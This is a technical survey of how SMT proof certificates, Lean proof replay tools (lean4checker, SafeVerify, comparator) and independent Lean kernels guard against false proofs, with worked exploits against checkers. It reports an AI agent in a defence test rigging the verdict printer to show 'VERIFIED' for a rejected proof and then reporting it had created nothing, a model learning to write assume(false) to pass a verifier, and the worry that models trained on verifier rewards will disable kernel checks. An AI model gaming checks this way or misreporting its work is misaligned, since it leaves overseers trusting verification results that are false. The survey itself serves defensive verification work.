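
SMT solvers are harder to standardize. *Alethe* (Schurr, 2021) points out that they combine a SAT solver with very different procedures for arithmetic and other theories, and also simplify formulas and choose instances of "for all" statements. A certificate has to justify all of this, and each solver does it differently. Alethe is a format meant for several solvers. It grew out of the solver veriT and can also be produced by cvc5, Z3's main competitor in program verification. Its usual checker, Carcara, is a Rust program much smaller than a solver, but *PICID*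 (2025) notes that it is not formally verified.

Other checkers rely on a proof assistant. *Extending SMTCoq, a Certified Checker for SMT* (Ekici, Mebsout and colleagues, 2016) describes a checker proved correct in Rocq. At the time, it supported one SAT solver, and veriT for equalities and linear integer arithmetic. *Lean-SMT* (2025) instead turns cvc5's certificates into Lean proofs, which Lean's kernel checks. It succeeded for 15,271 of 21,595 certificates (71%). *Hint-Based SMT Proof Reconstruction* (2026) describes a Lean tactic that takes only hints from cvc5 and writes a proof script that no longer needs the solver. Both Lean tools produce ordinary Lean proofs, so axiom reports and independent kernels work on them too.

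The main options today are:

| Solver | Certificate | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| CaDiCaL and other SAT solvers | LRAT | No arithmetic or other theories |
| cvc5 | CPC, its own format, or Alethe | Alethe covers fewer theories than CPC |
| Z3 | Its own format | Large steps; some theories and features missing |
| Sundance | eDRAT, an extension of a SAT format | No bit-vectors, nonlinear arithmetic or strings |
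| Philipp's extended Z3 | A format designed for Verus | No strings or arrays |

### Using certificates with Dafny and Verus

Neither tool's normal workflow uses any of this. Shah and colleagues write that program verifiers do not check solver proofs. One reason is that producing certificates slows solvers down. In their tests, the solvers proved the following shares of queries within 60 seconds:

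| Solver | Verus queries | Dafny queries |
|---|---|---|
| Z3 without certificates | 99.8% | 98.0% |
| Z3 with certificates | 97.7% | 66.5% |
| cvc5 with certificates | 95.3% | 69.8% |
| Sundance with certificates | 90.2% | 73.7% |

The queries came from projects already verified with Z3, a selection that favours Z3. Even so, a Dafny team that turned on Z3's certificates could expect to lose about a third of its proofs, at least until it rewrote them.

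Sundance is a new solver built for program verification. It has 13,612 lines of code, against 519,367 for Z3, and produces a certificate with every "unsat" answer. Shah and colleagues successfully checked every certificate from their tests except one, which timed out. However, their checker, Valido, can pass clauses like 4 and 5 above to other SMT solvers, and the check then relies on those solvers' answers being correct.

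Philipp comes closest to removing Z3 from Verus's trusted base. AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, extended Z3 to write certificates and built two checkers for them. One has a soundness proof in Isabelle, and Verus verified the other. The test covered 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages, including the checkers themselves. Both accepted 3,710 of the certificates, and a separate Isabelle-based checker handled the other 16, which involved bit-vectors.

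All of this took 1,345 seconds, about as long as the 1,405 seconds Verus needed to verify the packages. The ratio varied a lot between packages, and one took 75 seconds to verify and 545 to check. The packages were Philipp's own, and the agents designed the certificate format around them, so the perfect score doesn't show how well the method would work on other people's code.

### Valid certificates for the wrong problem

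A certificate proves that a particular formula has no solution, but that formula may differ from the one the verifier sent to the solver. Philipp found an example in Sundance. Solver input can include a command that removes earlier assumptions, and Sundance ignored it. When a script assumed x = 1, removed that assumption and then assumed x = 2, Sundance returned "unsat" and produced a certificate. A verified LRAT checker correctly accepted the certificate, because x can't be both 1 and 2, but the script's final query included only x = 2. A checker therefore has to read the original input instead of relying on the solver's version of it.

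Certificate checkers have bugs too. The checker lrat-check accepted an empty clause with no hints, which would make "unsat" provable for any formula. Philipp found faults in two other unverified checkers. The verified checkers rejected all the bad certificates, but code around a verified checker can still misreport its result. In a test of the project's defences, an AI agent changed the function that prints the verdict so that a setting on the computer could make it print "VERIFIED" for a rejected proof, and then stated in its final report that it had created nothing.

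No certificate can catch errors in Verus's front end. Philipp knows of three soundness bugs in the version of Verus used for the tests. Each lets Verus prove a false postcondition for an ordinary program that contains no `assume` or similar construct. In these cases, Verus generates the wrong formula and Z3 correctly answers "unsat", so the certificate passes every check.

### Checking the formulas

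Boogie has more than 30,000 lines of C#, and its developers change it often, so a correctness proof for the whole program would be hard to write and maintain. *Formally Validating a Practical Verification Condition Generator* (Parthasarathy, Müller and Summers, 2021) instead describes a modified version of Boogie that produces an Isabelle proof on each run. The proof shows that if the final formula Boogie generates is true, the input program is correct.

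The Isabelle proof covers three main steps. Boogie first replaces each loop with checks that its invariant holds at the start and that one pass through the loop preserves it. It then turns assignments into assumptions about numbered versions of each variable, so that m := b becomes the assumption m₁ = b. Finally, it generates the formula. If a program set m to 1 and later to 2, and Boogie mistakenly used the same version for both in the second step, it would make the contradictory assumptions m₁ = 1 and m₁ = 2, and every postcondition would follow. The Isabelle proof rules this out by checking that no version gets two values in this way.

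The method worked for 96 of 100 programs from Boogie's test suite that used only supported features or needed small changes to do so. The proof for a 22-line program that finds the maximum of an array had 1,944 lines, and Isabelle took about 20 seconds to check it. Parthasarathy and colleagues consider such times acceptable because a project needs these proofs only for release versions.

Dafny users can't just turn this on, because the supported part of Boogie excludes maps, which Dafny uses to represent memory. The proof also starts from the Boogie program, so Dafny's own translation must still be trusted. *Towards Trustworthy Automated Program Verifiers* (2024) applies the same idea one level higher, to Viper, another verification language that translates to Boogie. For Verus, Philipp's project validates the step from AIR to the solver's input. Reviewing agents repeatedly found errors in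 the project's definitions while its own tests all passed. In one case, two parts of the system read a specially written name differently, and a false query passed both the translation check and the certificate check. The agents fixed the error and kept the query as a test.

Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan (2025), in *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny*, take the opposite approach for a small subset of Dafny that includes loops, arrays and recursive methods. They wrote a new formula generator and compiler in HOL4, a proof assistant in the LCF tradition, and proved both correct once and for all. The compiler translates Dafny into CakeML, a version of ML that already has a verified compiler to machine code.

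Nezamabadi and colleagues' main example is McCarthy's 91 function, which calls itself twice and returns 91 for every n up to 100 and n − 10 for larger numbers. The final theorem is that the compiled CakeML function does this. Only the front end that reads the Dafny file remains unverified. They had to prove the generated formulas by hand and did so for only two of their examples. They plan to connect the generator to SMT solvers, which would make it practical for larger programs but bring back the need for certificates.

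### How many false programs get through

Researchers have looked for errors in these tools by fuzzing them, or running them on large numbers of generated inputs. The published totals often mix wrong acceptances with less serious bugs. *Testing Dafny* (Irfan, Porncharoenwase and colleagues, 2022) reports 31 bugs that Dafny's developers confirmed, but this total includes compiler bugs and correct programs that the verifier rejected. Two later tools, fuzz-d and DafnyFuzz, found 24 more bugs in Dafny's compiler, nine of them soundness issues. In those cases the verifier may have been right about the source code while the compiled program did something else. *Compiler Fuzzing in Continuous Integration* reports three more previously unknown compiler bugs, found while adding fuzzing to Dafny's development process.

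The dangerous solver error is a wrong "unsat", which can make a verifier accept an incorrect program. According to Philipp, earlier fuzzing studies found dozens of soundness bugs, most of them in Z3. Philipp's own tests found wrong "unsat" answers in Z3 and several other solvers. In one example, Z3 with default settings answered "unsat" when asked for a set B that contains 0, lies within {0, 1, 2, 3} and has a union with itself of size 4, although B = {0, 1, 2, 3} meets all three conditions. But Verus never generates formulas with this type of set, and none of the other Z3 errors Philipp found could affect the tested Verus queries.

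### Whether it is worth the cost

Leonardo de Moura helped write Z3 and later started Lean, but the two systems require very different kinds of trust. A Lean user can check one proof with several independently written kernels, while a Dafny user normally has only Z3's answer. However, in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, Donaldson (2026), who has worked on fuzzing Dafny, is not fully convinced that bugs in verifiers pose much real danger. This doubt seems reasonable for code that people write in good faith, because a solver bug does harm only if it happens to hide a real mistake in the program, and most known bugs involve unusual formulas.

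The risk is higher with AI-written code. Philipp argues that an agent rewarded for passing the verifier has a strong incentive to find solver bugs. But the cheating Philipp cites was much simpler. For example, a model in the AlphaVerus system learned to write `assume(false)`, which an assumption report would catch. So a project with limited time should audit assumptions and specifications first.

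An easy next step is to send the same formulas to a second solver. If Z3 and cvc5 agree, an accidental solver error is much less likely, though their agreement is not a proof. Certificates make most sense for the release version of security-critical code, where a team has time to run the checks once and rewrite the proofs that fail.

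## Replaying a Lean proof in a separate process

A theorem can have a clean axiom report even if Lean's kernel never checked its proof. Limperg (2023), in *PSA about trusting Lean proofs*, warned Lean's users about this in September 2023. The example is a custom command, a few lines long, that writes a new entry directly into Lean's environment:

```
name:        falso
statement:   False
proof term:  False
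```

The proof term for `falso` is invalid because it is False itself, which is a proposition, not a proof of False. The kernel would reject it, but the command adds it to the environment without sending it to the kernel, and Lean assumes that everything in the environment has already been checked. The author can then use `falso` to prove anything. Kevin Buzzard ran `#print axioms` on a theorem proved this way, and Lean reported that it did not depend on any axioms.

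Mario Carneiro had known about the trick for some time. In Lean 3 the environment was a C++ object that users could change only through official functions, but in Lean 4 it is ordinary Lean data. Carneiro did not consider the trick a soundness bug, because the kernel never saw the proof, and he thought nobody would write such code by accident. Eric Wieser was less sure, since a badly written metaprogram could also add declarations without sending them to the kernel. Buzzard remarked that it would be interesting when language models discovered the trick and started winning olympiad medals with it.

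Sebastian Ullrich, one of Lean's developers, replied that running metaprograms in the same process as the checker is inherently a problem. The remedy is replay: sending the finished declarations through a kernel again in a fresh process where no metaprogram runs.

### From lean4checker to leanchecker

When Lean builds a file, it saves the declarations and proof terms in a compiled `.olean` file. Three days after Limperg's warning, Lean's developers released lean4checker, which reads these files and adds each declaration to an environment again, this time through the kernel. lean4checker doesn't use Lean's elaborator or run any tactics. The kernel rejects `falso` because its proof term has type Prop instead of False.

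The first version of lean4checker had a loophole, which Henrik Böving spotted within hours. Lean defines False as an inductive type with no constructors. When the kernel replays an inductive type, it generates the constructors itself, so lean4checker ignored the ones in the compiled file. Carneiro wrote a file that added a fake constructor to False. Any theorem in that file that used the constructor failed the check. But lean4checker accepted a file's imports without checking them, so a second file could import the fake constructor, use it and pass.

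The developers closed the loophole the same day. According to Lean's documentation, the replay function now compares the stored constructors and recursors (the rules for reasoning by cases and induction) with those the kernel generates. The developers also added a `--fresh` option that replays all the imports as well.

Lean has included the tool under the name `leanchecker` since version 4.28.0, according to Reservoir's *Deprecated*, a notice on the old tool's page in Lean's package registry. The following commands check one file and then the same file with all its imports:

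```
lake env leanchecker MyProject.Main
lake env leanchecker --fresh MyProject.Main
```

The ordinary check is fast enough to run routinely. In 2023 it would have added about six minutes to each automated test of Mathlib. Srinivas (2024), in *CI Lean Environment Check*, advised a large collaborative algebra project to add it before accepting AI-written proofs. Lean's manual recommends it for automated tests partly because it also catches unintentional bugs in how Lean keeps track of declarations, for example when it processes proofs in parallel.

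A replayed proof still needs an axiom report. `leanchecker` accepts a theorem that depends on `sorry`, because `sorryAx` is a declared axiom and the kernel allows axioms. It also accepts Rute's theorem that 1 + 0 = 0, whose proof is valid for the redefined addition. It also cannot reject a theorem that never entered the environment, as with DeepSeek's faulty proofs.

### SafeVerify

SafeVerify also compares the submitted proof with a trusted statement. It takes two compiled files, a target containing the statement and a submission containing the proposed proof. According to Reservoir's *SafeVerify*, the tool first replays both files through the kernel, then checks that every declaration in the target has a match in the submission with the same name, kind and type. It rejects any axiom outside the standard three, including axioms from native evaluation.

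SafeVerify catches the altered addition. Both files display the statement as 1 + 0 = 0, but the underlying terms differ because one refers to addition and the other to multiplication. SafeVerify also catches a theorem that never entered the environment, which it reports as missing from the submission.

For a definition, the body must match too, unless the target left it unfinished. SafeVerify treats a definition as unfinished if it depends on `sorry`, even through another definition, and this can allow more than the target's author intended:

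```
def double (n : Nat) : Nat := sorry

def Correct : Prop := ∀ n, double n = 2 * n

theorem double_correct : Correct := sorry
```

The submission should fill in `double` and prove that it is correct. But `Correct` mentions `double`, so it depends on `sorry` as well, and SafeVerify lets the submission change its body. A solver could define `Correct` as True and prove the theorem without writing a useful function. The recommended solution is to make the function an input:

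```
def Correct (f : Nat → Nat) : Prop := ∀ n, f n = 2 * n

theorem double_correct : Correct double := sorry
```

`Correct` no longer depends on `sorry`, so the submission has to leave it alone.

SafeVerify replays only the submitted file, not its imports. It also takes compiled files as input, and compiling a Lean file runs its metaprograms, which can change other files on the computer. In the 2023 discussion, Anne Baanen pointed out that a Lean file could replace lean4checker with a program that always reports success. Reservoir therefore suggests compiling submissions in a sandbox, which limits what a program can read and change. The maintainers of PutnamBench's leaderboard have used SafeVerify for some submissions.

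### How comparator works

Comparator makes the same kind of comparison but includes the sandbox and treats the compiled file as potentially malicious. Böving was writing it for the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, when Rute asked how it would work (*FRO's new verifier*, 2025).

An `.olean` file is essentially a copy of Lean's data as laid out in memory, including pointers from one object to another. Lean can load these files quickly because it follows the pointers without checking them. A specially crafted file could therefore disrupt or even take over a program that reads it, including a proof checker. Comparator avoids this risk by never loading the solver's `.olean` file into its own process.

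The person who sets the problem writes a challenge file, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The solver writes a solution file with the same statement and a real proof:

```
-- Challenge.lean
theorem double_eq (n : Nat) : n + n = 2 * n := sorry

-- Solution.lean
theorem double_eq (n : Nat) : n + n = 2 * n := by omega
```

Reservoir's *Comparator* gives the steps that follow:

1. Comparator builds the challenge in a sandbox.
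2. A separate program, also in a sandbox, reads the compiled challenge and writes its declarations and proof terms to an export file, which is plain text.
3. Comparator builds and exports the solution in the same way.
4. Outside the sandbox, comparator reads both exports. It checks that the statement of `double_eq` is the same in each, along with every definition the statement uses, directly or indirectly.
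5. It checks that the solution's proof uses only permitted axioms.
6. It replays the solution through Lean's kernel and, if the user wants, runs other kernels on the export file.

Comparator exports the challenge before any of the solver's code runs, so that code can't change the statement that comparator uses. During step 3, the solution can do anything to Lean's environment, but comparator takes only text from it. An attacker who took over the export program could choose that text, but comparator would still check it like any other submission. An entry like `falso` would reach the kernel in step 6 and fail.

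Step 4 always includes the built-in declarations that the kernel treats specially, even if the statement doesn't use them. Joseph Myers asked in October 2025 about solutions that tamper with Lean's basic library. Böving conceded that a solution could in principle change a part of the library that the challenge never mentioned, though he thought such an attack unlikely.

Comparator rejects a pair of statements that differ as terms, even if they mean the same thing to Lean's kernel. This can produce false alarms, because extra lines at the top of a file may affect how Lean translates the same text. ByteDance's Seed-Prover team had this problem even with a more lenient comparison. Thomas Zhu explained in Rute (2025), *Does anyone use Comparator?*, that adding `open Classical` before a theorem sometimes changed the statement enough to fail their check. Strict comparison still has an advantage,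 because false alarms are usually easy to investigate and a lenient checker needs rules for which differences are harmless.

### Configuration and open definitions

Lean now includes comparator as the command `lake comparator`, which The Lean Language Reference's *Lake* documents. The author of the challenge supplies a configuration file, by default `comparator.json`:

```
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
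  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["double_eq"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
  "external_kernels": {"nanoda": ["nanoda_bin"]}
}
```

The first four entries are required. The last one adds nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, and the solution must then pass both kernels. The `--paranoid` option adds all the external checkers that come with Lean. Comparator returns exit code 0 if it accepts the solution, 1 if it rejects it, and 2 if it could not run the check, so a script can distinguish a bad proof from a broken setup.

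Some problems ask for an object, such as a number with a certain property, as well as a proof. An optional entry, `definition_names`, lists the definitions that the solver may fill in. Every other definition that the statement uses must match the challenge. In the `double` example, `definition_names` would list only `double`, and a solver who changed `Correct` would fail.

Someone still has to look at the solver's definitions. For example, a challenge might ask whether a conjecture C is true by letting the solver define a proposition `Answer` and requiring a proof of C ↔ `Answer`. The challenge's author expects the solver to choose True or False, but the solver can define `Answer` as C and prove C ↔ C. Comparator would accept this. According to Reservoir, every solution of this kind needs an additional check, possibly by a person.

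### What comparator assumes

The Lean Language Reference lists seven conditions for relying on comparator's result:

1. The challenge file and everything it imports are trustworthy.
2. The project's build configuration, its list of dependency versions and the dependencies themselves are trustworthy.
3. The build starts from a clean state, with no existing `.lake` directory, where Lean keeps compiled files.
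4. The sandbox program, bubblewrap, is available. It works only on Linux.
5. The user running comparator does not have administrator privileges.
6. No soundness bug makes all the kernels in use accept the same incorrect proof.
7. The solution does not exploit unknown flaws in other software or in the hardware.

The second condition limits which files a solver may edit. In Lean Eval, a benchmark that uses comparator, solvers write `Submission.lean` and any helper files. According to Reservoir's *lean eval*, they should not edit the challenge, the configuration or `Solution.lean`, a fixed file that connects their theorem to the challenge.

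An earlier version of the third condition required that the solution had never been compiled before, because compiling it could have let its code change the challenge file. This worried Boris Alexeev, who used AI on problems posed by Paul Erdős and compiled each solution many times while working on it. Chris Henson suggested running comparator on a fresh copy of the project, which solves this as long as the original challenge is stored where the solution's code could not access it.

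The sandbox makes the system's files read-only, hides users' home directories and allows the solution to write only to the project's `.lake` directory. It allows network access only for fetching dependencies. The `--inadvisably-no-sandbox` option turns all this off, and the result is then not trustworthy unless the user isolates the code in some other way. Comparator can also start from existing export files, which is useful when only the author of a large proof has the computing power to build it. In that case, Comparator doesn't confirm that the export files came from the project's source files.

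The first condition is the hardest to satisfy when no challenge existed before the proof. Rute wanted a tool that could extract a challenge from a finished AI-written project, so people would have to read only the theorem and its definitions. Böving called this an easy trap, because the untrusted project would supply the statement that comparator is supposed to trust. Rute also suggested rewriting the statement independently and using the existing proof to prove the new version. That is safer if the theorem is short. For a long one, like the one from the MIP* = RE project, an expert has to read the extracted statement and its definitions.

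### Too slow for training

In October 2025, comparator took 20 seconds on one processor core to check a solution to an Erdős problem. It re-checks the Mathlib results behind a proof instead of trusting them. This is fast enough for a final check, but reinforcement learning may need to check huge numbers of proofs. Limperg pointed out that expensive GPUs sit idle during these checks, and Böving guessed that a training system would need an answer in a second or less.

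Treating every theorem from a trusted library as a permitted axiom can speed up the check, because the kernel doesn't have to recheck their proofs. Böving did not want to add this to comparator, because "comparator accepted it" would then mean different things depending on the settings. Niels Voss asked that any faster tool at least have a different name.

Rute warned that without a fast checker, AI companies would train models to exploit weaknesses in Lean's front end and might not notice. For example, a model told that its proof failed in the kernel could turn the kernel check off. It would be reasonable to check every proof during training with a faster tool that trusts Mathlib, and to run comparator on a sample of those proofs and on all published results.

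Few people seem to have used comparator at first. When Rute asked in December 2025, Alexeev had been checking proofs by hand or with a script he described as easily exploitable. The Seed-Prover team had used neither comparator nor SafeVerify. James Hanson tried to set comparator up a few days later and spent hours dealing with incompatible versions of Lean and the export program. Lean's current release avoids this mismatch because it includes a matching export program.

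### A number that was neither small nor large

Two days after getting comparator to work, Hanson found a false proof that comparator rejected but lean4checker and SafeVerify accepted. In *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, Hanson (2026) posted a short file that appeared to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and whose axiom report listed only `propext`. Trail of Bits later produced a "proof" of the same theorem, but its axiom report included a native axiom.

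Hanson's file used unsafe code, which Lean allows to break the rules of its type system, to create an object that Lean treated as a natural number but that was not stored in memory as a valid one. A metaprogram then put this object into an ordinary definition. The kernel normally uses fast built-in arithmetic for natural numbers, which assumes that they are well formed. For this object, the arithmetic showed that the number was neither at most 2⁶³ − 1 nor greater than 2⁶³ − 1. Every natural number must be one or the other, so Hanson could use the contradiction to prove anything.

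Replaying the proof did not help, because the `.olean` file preserved the malformed object. lean4checker loaded it, ran the same checks with the same kernel, and got the same wrong results. Comparator's export step wrote the number out as text, 4294967296. Comparator then read this back as an ordinary number, which is less than 2⁶³ − 1, and the proof failed.

SafeVerify should also have rejected the file for containing unsafe definitions, which its developer had meant to ban. The tool checked for them only after replaying the file, and replay skips unsafe definitions, so the check found none. The developer moved the check before the replay and published the fix about five and a half hours after Hanson's post.

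The fix stops this example, but SafeVerify still reads `.olean` files. Böving argued that the problem was not specific to natural numbers, because an attacker could probably craft a compiled file with other kinds of malformed data. In normal use, the kernel is fast partly because it assumes its input is well formed, and Böving did not think it could check every pointer it follows. Lean's manual still warns that lean4checker does not validate the format of `.olean` files. The export step is therefore worth the extra time for a proof from an untrusted source.

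### Which tool catches which failure

Exporting a proof doesn't help if the kernel has a bug that well-formed input can trigger. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) records two such soundness bugs, both fixed in that release, which affected comparator users who relied on Lean's kernel alone. The release also fixed three soundness bugs that did not affect comparator. An earlier edition of Lean's manual noted that comparator used only the official kernel. The current edition recommends `--paranoid` whenever a proof might be malicious.

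The table describes `leanchecker` run with `--fresh` and comparator configured to permit only the standard axioms. None of the tools can check whether the trusted statement means what its author intended.

| Failure | Axiom report | `leanchecker` | SafeVerify | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sorry` in the proof or a result it uses | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Custom axiom | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
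| Theorem added without a kernel check | No | Yes | Yes, but not in imported files | Yes |
| Statement altered by new notation or definitions | No | No | Yes, if the target fixes the definitions | Yes |
| Malformed data in the compiled file | No | No | Hanson's example, since the fix | Yes |
| Kernel bug that survives export | No | No | No | Only if another kernel rejects the proof |

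## Independent kernels and the Lean Kernel Arena

If Lean's official kernel has a bug that an ordinary export file can trigger, replaying the proof in a clean process repeats the mistake. A second kernel without that bug may still reject the proof. Several people have therefore written their own kernels, and a public test site, the Lean Kernel Arena, compares them.

### What a second kernel has to do

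The kernel first reads the export file, whose format suits machines better than people. Each part of an expression has a numbered entry, and entries refer to each other by number. In *Lean Kernel Arena* (Breitner, 2026), the chat discussion accompanying the site's launch, James Hanson gave the example of the theorem n + succ m = succ (n + m), where succ adds one to a number. Its export file has 572 lines, including the definitions the theorem needs.

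The kernel then infers the type of each proof term and compares it with the statement. This comparison is harder than it sounds because two expressions can count as equal without looking alike. For example, the proof of Hanson's theorem is just `rfl`, which proves that an expression equals itself. To accept it, the kernel has to unfold the definition of addition and compute to check that `n + succ m` and `succ (n + m)` count as equal.

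*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes how Lean checks whether two expressions are equal. Lean tries quick tests first, such as whether the expressions are the same object in memory or whether it has already found them equal. It then simplifies both sides a little and checks whether they are proofs of the same proposition, since any two such proofs count as equal. If they are not, it compares functions and arguments, and unfolds definitions where necessary. The order matters because the comparison could take impractically long in the worst case.

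The method is also incomplete, so it can miss equalities that Lean's rules allow. A kernel that misses one may reject a valid proof. This is inconvenient but doesn't make the kernel unsound, whereas accepting a false equality might.

### A false rule for the natural numbers

The kernel also has to check inductive types, including their recursors, which are the rules for computing and reasoning by cases. For natural numbers, the recursor takes a value z for zero and a function s for the step from n to n + 1:

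```
Nat.rec z s zero     = z
Nat.rec z s (succ n) = s n (Nat.rec z s n)
```

Lean uses this to compute a + b, starting from a and adding 1 to it b times, so z is a and s adds 1 to the previous result. The second rule then gives Hanson's theorem.

The export file contains these rules, but a kernel shouldn't trust them. They follow from the list of constructors, so it can generate them itself and compare. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* describes a file of 128 lines that exploits a kernel that fails to do so. The file replaces the second rule with

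```
Nat.rec z s (succ n) = z
```

Under this rule, a + succ m is a, because the recursion stops at once. One way to reach a contradiction from there is as follows:

1. For any m, the false rule reduces 0 + succ m to 0, so the file can prove that 0 + succ m = 0.
2. Setting m to 0 gives 0 + 1 = 0.
3. For specific numbers, the kernel uses its built-in arithmetic instead of the recursor. This correctly gives 0 + 1 = 1, so 1 = 0.
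4. The built-in equality test returns true for 0 and 0, and false for 1 and 0. Since 1 = 0, the two results must be the same, so true = false, and False follows.

A checker can accept the false proof if a bug makes it compare the file's rules with themselves, because that comparison always succeeds. The independent kernel nanoda accepted the proof until its developer fixed the bug, while the official kernel rejects it.

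### nanoda and lean4lean

Chris Bailey, who wrote *Type Checking in Lean 4*, developed nanoda in Rust. nanoda lets the user list the permitted axioms, and it can print the axioms a file uses. It checks Mathlib in about half the official kernel's time. Bailey says this is because nanoda only does checking and can use simpler data structures and memory management.

Separate code is especially useful for built-in arithmetic, because each checker normally relies on a different library for large numbers. In 2022, for example, the official kernel had a bug involving large numbers that nanoda did not have. The false recursor rule bug affected nanoda but not the official kernel. Anyone who required both kernels to accept a proof was protected from both bugs.

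lean4lean, by Mario Carneiro, is a kernel written in Lean itself. It was the first complete alternative to the official kernel for Lean 4 and can check all of Mathlib. However, Carneiro followed the C++ code closely, so the two programs do the same things in the same order. Most of the bugs and oddities he found while working on lean4lean were also in the official kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* says outright that it is "not really an independent implementation".

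The two kernels also share the data structure that represents expressions. Carneiro found a soundness bug in that shared code when he tried to prove lean4lean correct. A counter could overflow, after which Lean treated an expression containing a variable as if it contained none. Running lean4lean as a second checker would probably not have revealed the bug.

The similarity suits lean4lean's purpose, because a proof that lean4lean is correct also provides some evidence about the C++ code. But lean4lean is weaker than nanoda as a second check on a suspicious proof. It does make some checks that the official kernel omits. For example, it confirms that the file's definition of addition obeys the usual equations before using built-in arithmetic for it. The official kernel omits this check because an attacker could exploit its absence only by replacing Lean's basic library.

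### How the arena works

Joachim Breitner started the Lean Kernel Arena in January 2026. It runs every checker on the same export files and records whether each one accepts or rejects them. In February it had five separate checkers, including a deliberately simple one by Breitner. The number rose to seven in March and 36 by late November.

According to the Lean Kernel Arena, the late November suite had 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 corner cases with no set answer. The suite includes a tutorial of 141 tests, each covering one feature of Lean's type system. Other tests measure speed, contain whole libraries or reproduce past bugs. One test came from undefined behaviour in the official kernel (C++ code whose result the language does not specify), according to the results page for *always-decline*, a dummy checker in the Arena.

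A checker may also decline a test, for example because it doesn't support some feature. Crashes and timeouts count as declined too, and declined tests don't count as errors. The arena ranks checkers by the following criteria, using each one only to break ties in those before it:

1. the number of invalid proofs accepted
2. the number of valid proofs rejected
3. the time taken to check Mathlib, with checkers that can't do so placed last
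4. the number of tests declined

This order rightly puts soundness first, but it produces some odd rankings. lean4lean checks Mathlib and accepts no invalid proofs, but it rejects seven valid ones. It therefore ranks below overfull, a kernel written in the typesetting language TeX, which runs out of time on Mathlib and declines 50 of the 150 valid proofs. A program that declined every test would make no errors, so the number of declined tests matters when comparing two checkers with no errors.

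### The results in November 2026

Eleven of the 36 checkers, including the official kernel and its nightly version, gave the right answer on all 247 tests that have one. Another 16 accepted no invalid proof but declined some tests or rejected valid proofs. The other nine each accepted one to six invalid proofs.

The table shows a selection:

| Checker | Language | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected | Time for Mathlib |
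|---|---|---|---|---|
| nano-lean | Rust | 0 | 0 | 63 seconds |
| rpylean | Python | 4 | 0 | 96 seconds |
| nanoda | Rust | 0 | 0 | 16.0 minutes |
| official (4.35.0) | C++ | 0 | 0 | 33.7 minutes |
| lean4lean | Lean | 0 | 7 | 40.3 minutes |
| tenet-hs | Haskell | 0 | 0 | 53.5 minutes |
| nanoclo-fortran | Fortran | 6 | 0 | Crashed |

Mathlib's export file is 5.9 GB, and 25 checkers accept it, with reported times from 63 seconds to 53.5 minutes. The arena calculates these times by counting processor instructions and converting them at a fixed rate, so that results from different machines are comparable. A checker that uses several processor cores could finish sooner than its reported time.

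Accepting Mathlib shows that a checker supports most of Lean, but not that it is sound, because a program that accepted everything would pass instantly. rpylean accepts Mathlib faster than all but four other checkers, but it also accepts four invalid proofs. The tests with invalid proofs are therefore more informative for choosing a second kernel, and Breitner particularly asks for more of them on his site.

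A checker's own description cannot replace these tests. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes that kernel as sound by construction for whatever it accepts, but the kernel accepted two invalid proofs in the November round.

False rejections can be a problem too. One of the seven valid proofs that lean4lean rejects is a 1.5 GB file called `navier-stokes-euler`. A reader who checked it with lean4lean alone might wrongly conclude that the proof was invalid.

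### Do several kernels multiply safety?

The usual argument for several kernels is a short calculation. Suppose a kernel has probability p of accepting a particular false proof. If k kernels each have this probability and their errors are independent, the probability that all of them accept it is

pᵏ.

With p = 1/100, one kernel fails once in a hundred cases and three fail together once in a million.

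Everything here depends on independence, which means that one kernel's failure tells us nothing about whether another will fail. Without that assumption, the probability that kernels A and B both fail is

P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A fails).

If B is an exact copy of A, the second factor is 1 and the extra check adds nothing. *Type Checking in Lean 4* compares external checkers to overlapping circles in a Venn diagram. A user who runs several checkers only has to trust that no soundness bug lies in the region where all the circles overlap. This region shrinks quickly as the user adds checkers with independent errors, but it may hardly shrink if the kernels are related.

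The arena's results suggest that the checkers' errors are not independent. Six of the nine checkers that accept invalid proofs accept the same one, `rec-rule-proof-irrel-nested`. Judging by its name, it contains a false recursor rule for a nested inductive type, and the rule appears correct when a checker treats all proofs of a proposition as equal.

Some of the six are versions of the same program, so a fair comparison should include only one from each family. That leaves nanoclo, vow-lean-kernel, lazylean and metalean-slow, which accept 2, 2, 3 and 4 invalid proofs. If each checker's errors fell at random among the 97 tests, the expected number of tests that all four get wrong would be

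97 × (2/97) × (2/97) × (3/97) × (4/97) ≈ 1/19,000.

Choosing these four after seeing the results makes the coincidence look more surprising than it is. But judging by their names, the nine checkers belong to about seven families, and even if any four of the seven could have coincided, the expected number of such coincidences would be only about 1/700. The tests are clearly not equally difficult, and different programmers make mistakes on the same hard ones.

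The nine checkers accept an invalid proof 29 times in total, and 21 of these cases involve tests whose names mention recursors or nested types. Lean's developers added nested inductive types to the Lean 4 kernel, and Carneiro notes that these types complicate the theory considerably.

Checkers can also make the same errors because they share code. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanobruijn"* describes a fork of nanoda, in which the developer copied nanoda's code and changed how it handles variables. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes another fork from an earlier round. The list of 36 also includes three versions of tenet and two each of several other checkers. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"*, by contrast, describes its kernel as written from scratch and "Not a nanoda fork".

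Programmers who write their own kernels may still unknowingly copy a mistake from the official one if they read its code to find out what a checker should do. Breitner said that there was little else to rely on as a specification. The arena has kernels written in COBOL, assembly language and Solidity, the last of which runs on Ethereum's virtual machine, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "evmlean"*. This variety protects against bugs in any one compiler or number library, but not against a shared misunderstanding of Lean's rules.

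Developers repair their kernels until they pass the arena's public tests. This makes the kernels more alike in one respect, because any remaining bugs are ones the tests miss, and several kernels may share them. A perfect score is therefore good evidence that a kernel resists known attacks but weaker evidence that it resists new ones.

A contradiction in Lean's logic would affect every kernel that implements the logic correctly. In a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2023), Carneiro considered this less likely than programming errors. He said he had "more real worries" about the kernel accepting things that are not theorems of Lean's type theory, because a big program has a lot of room for trivial errors.

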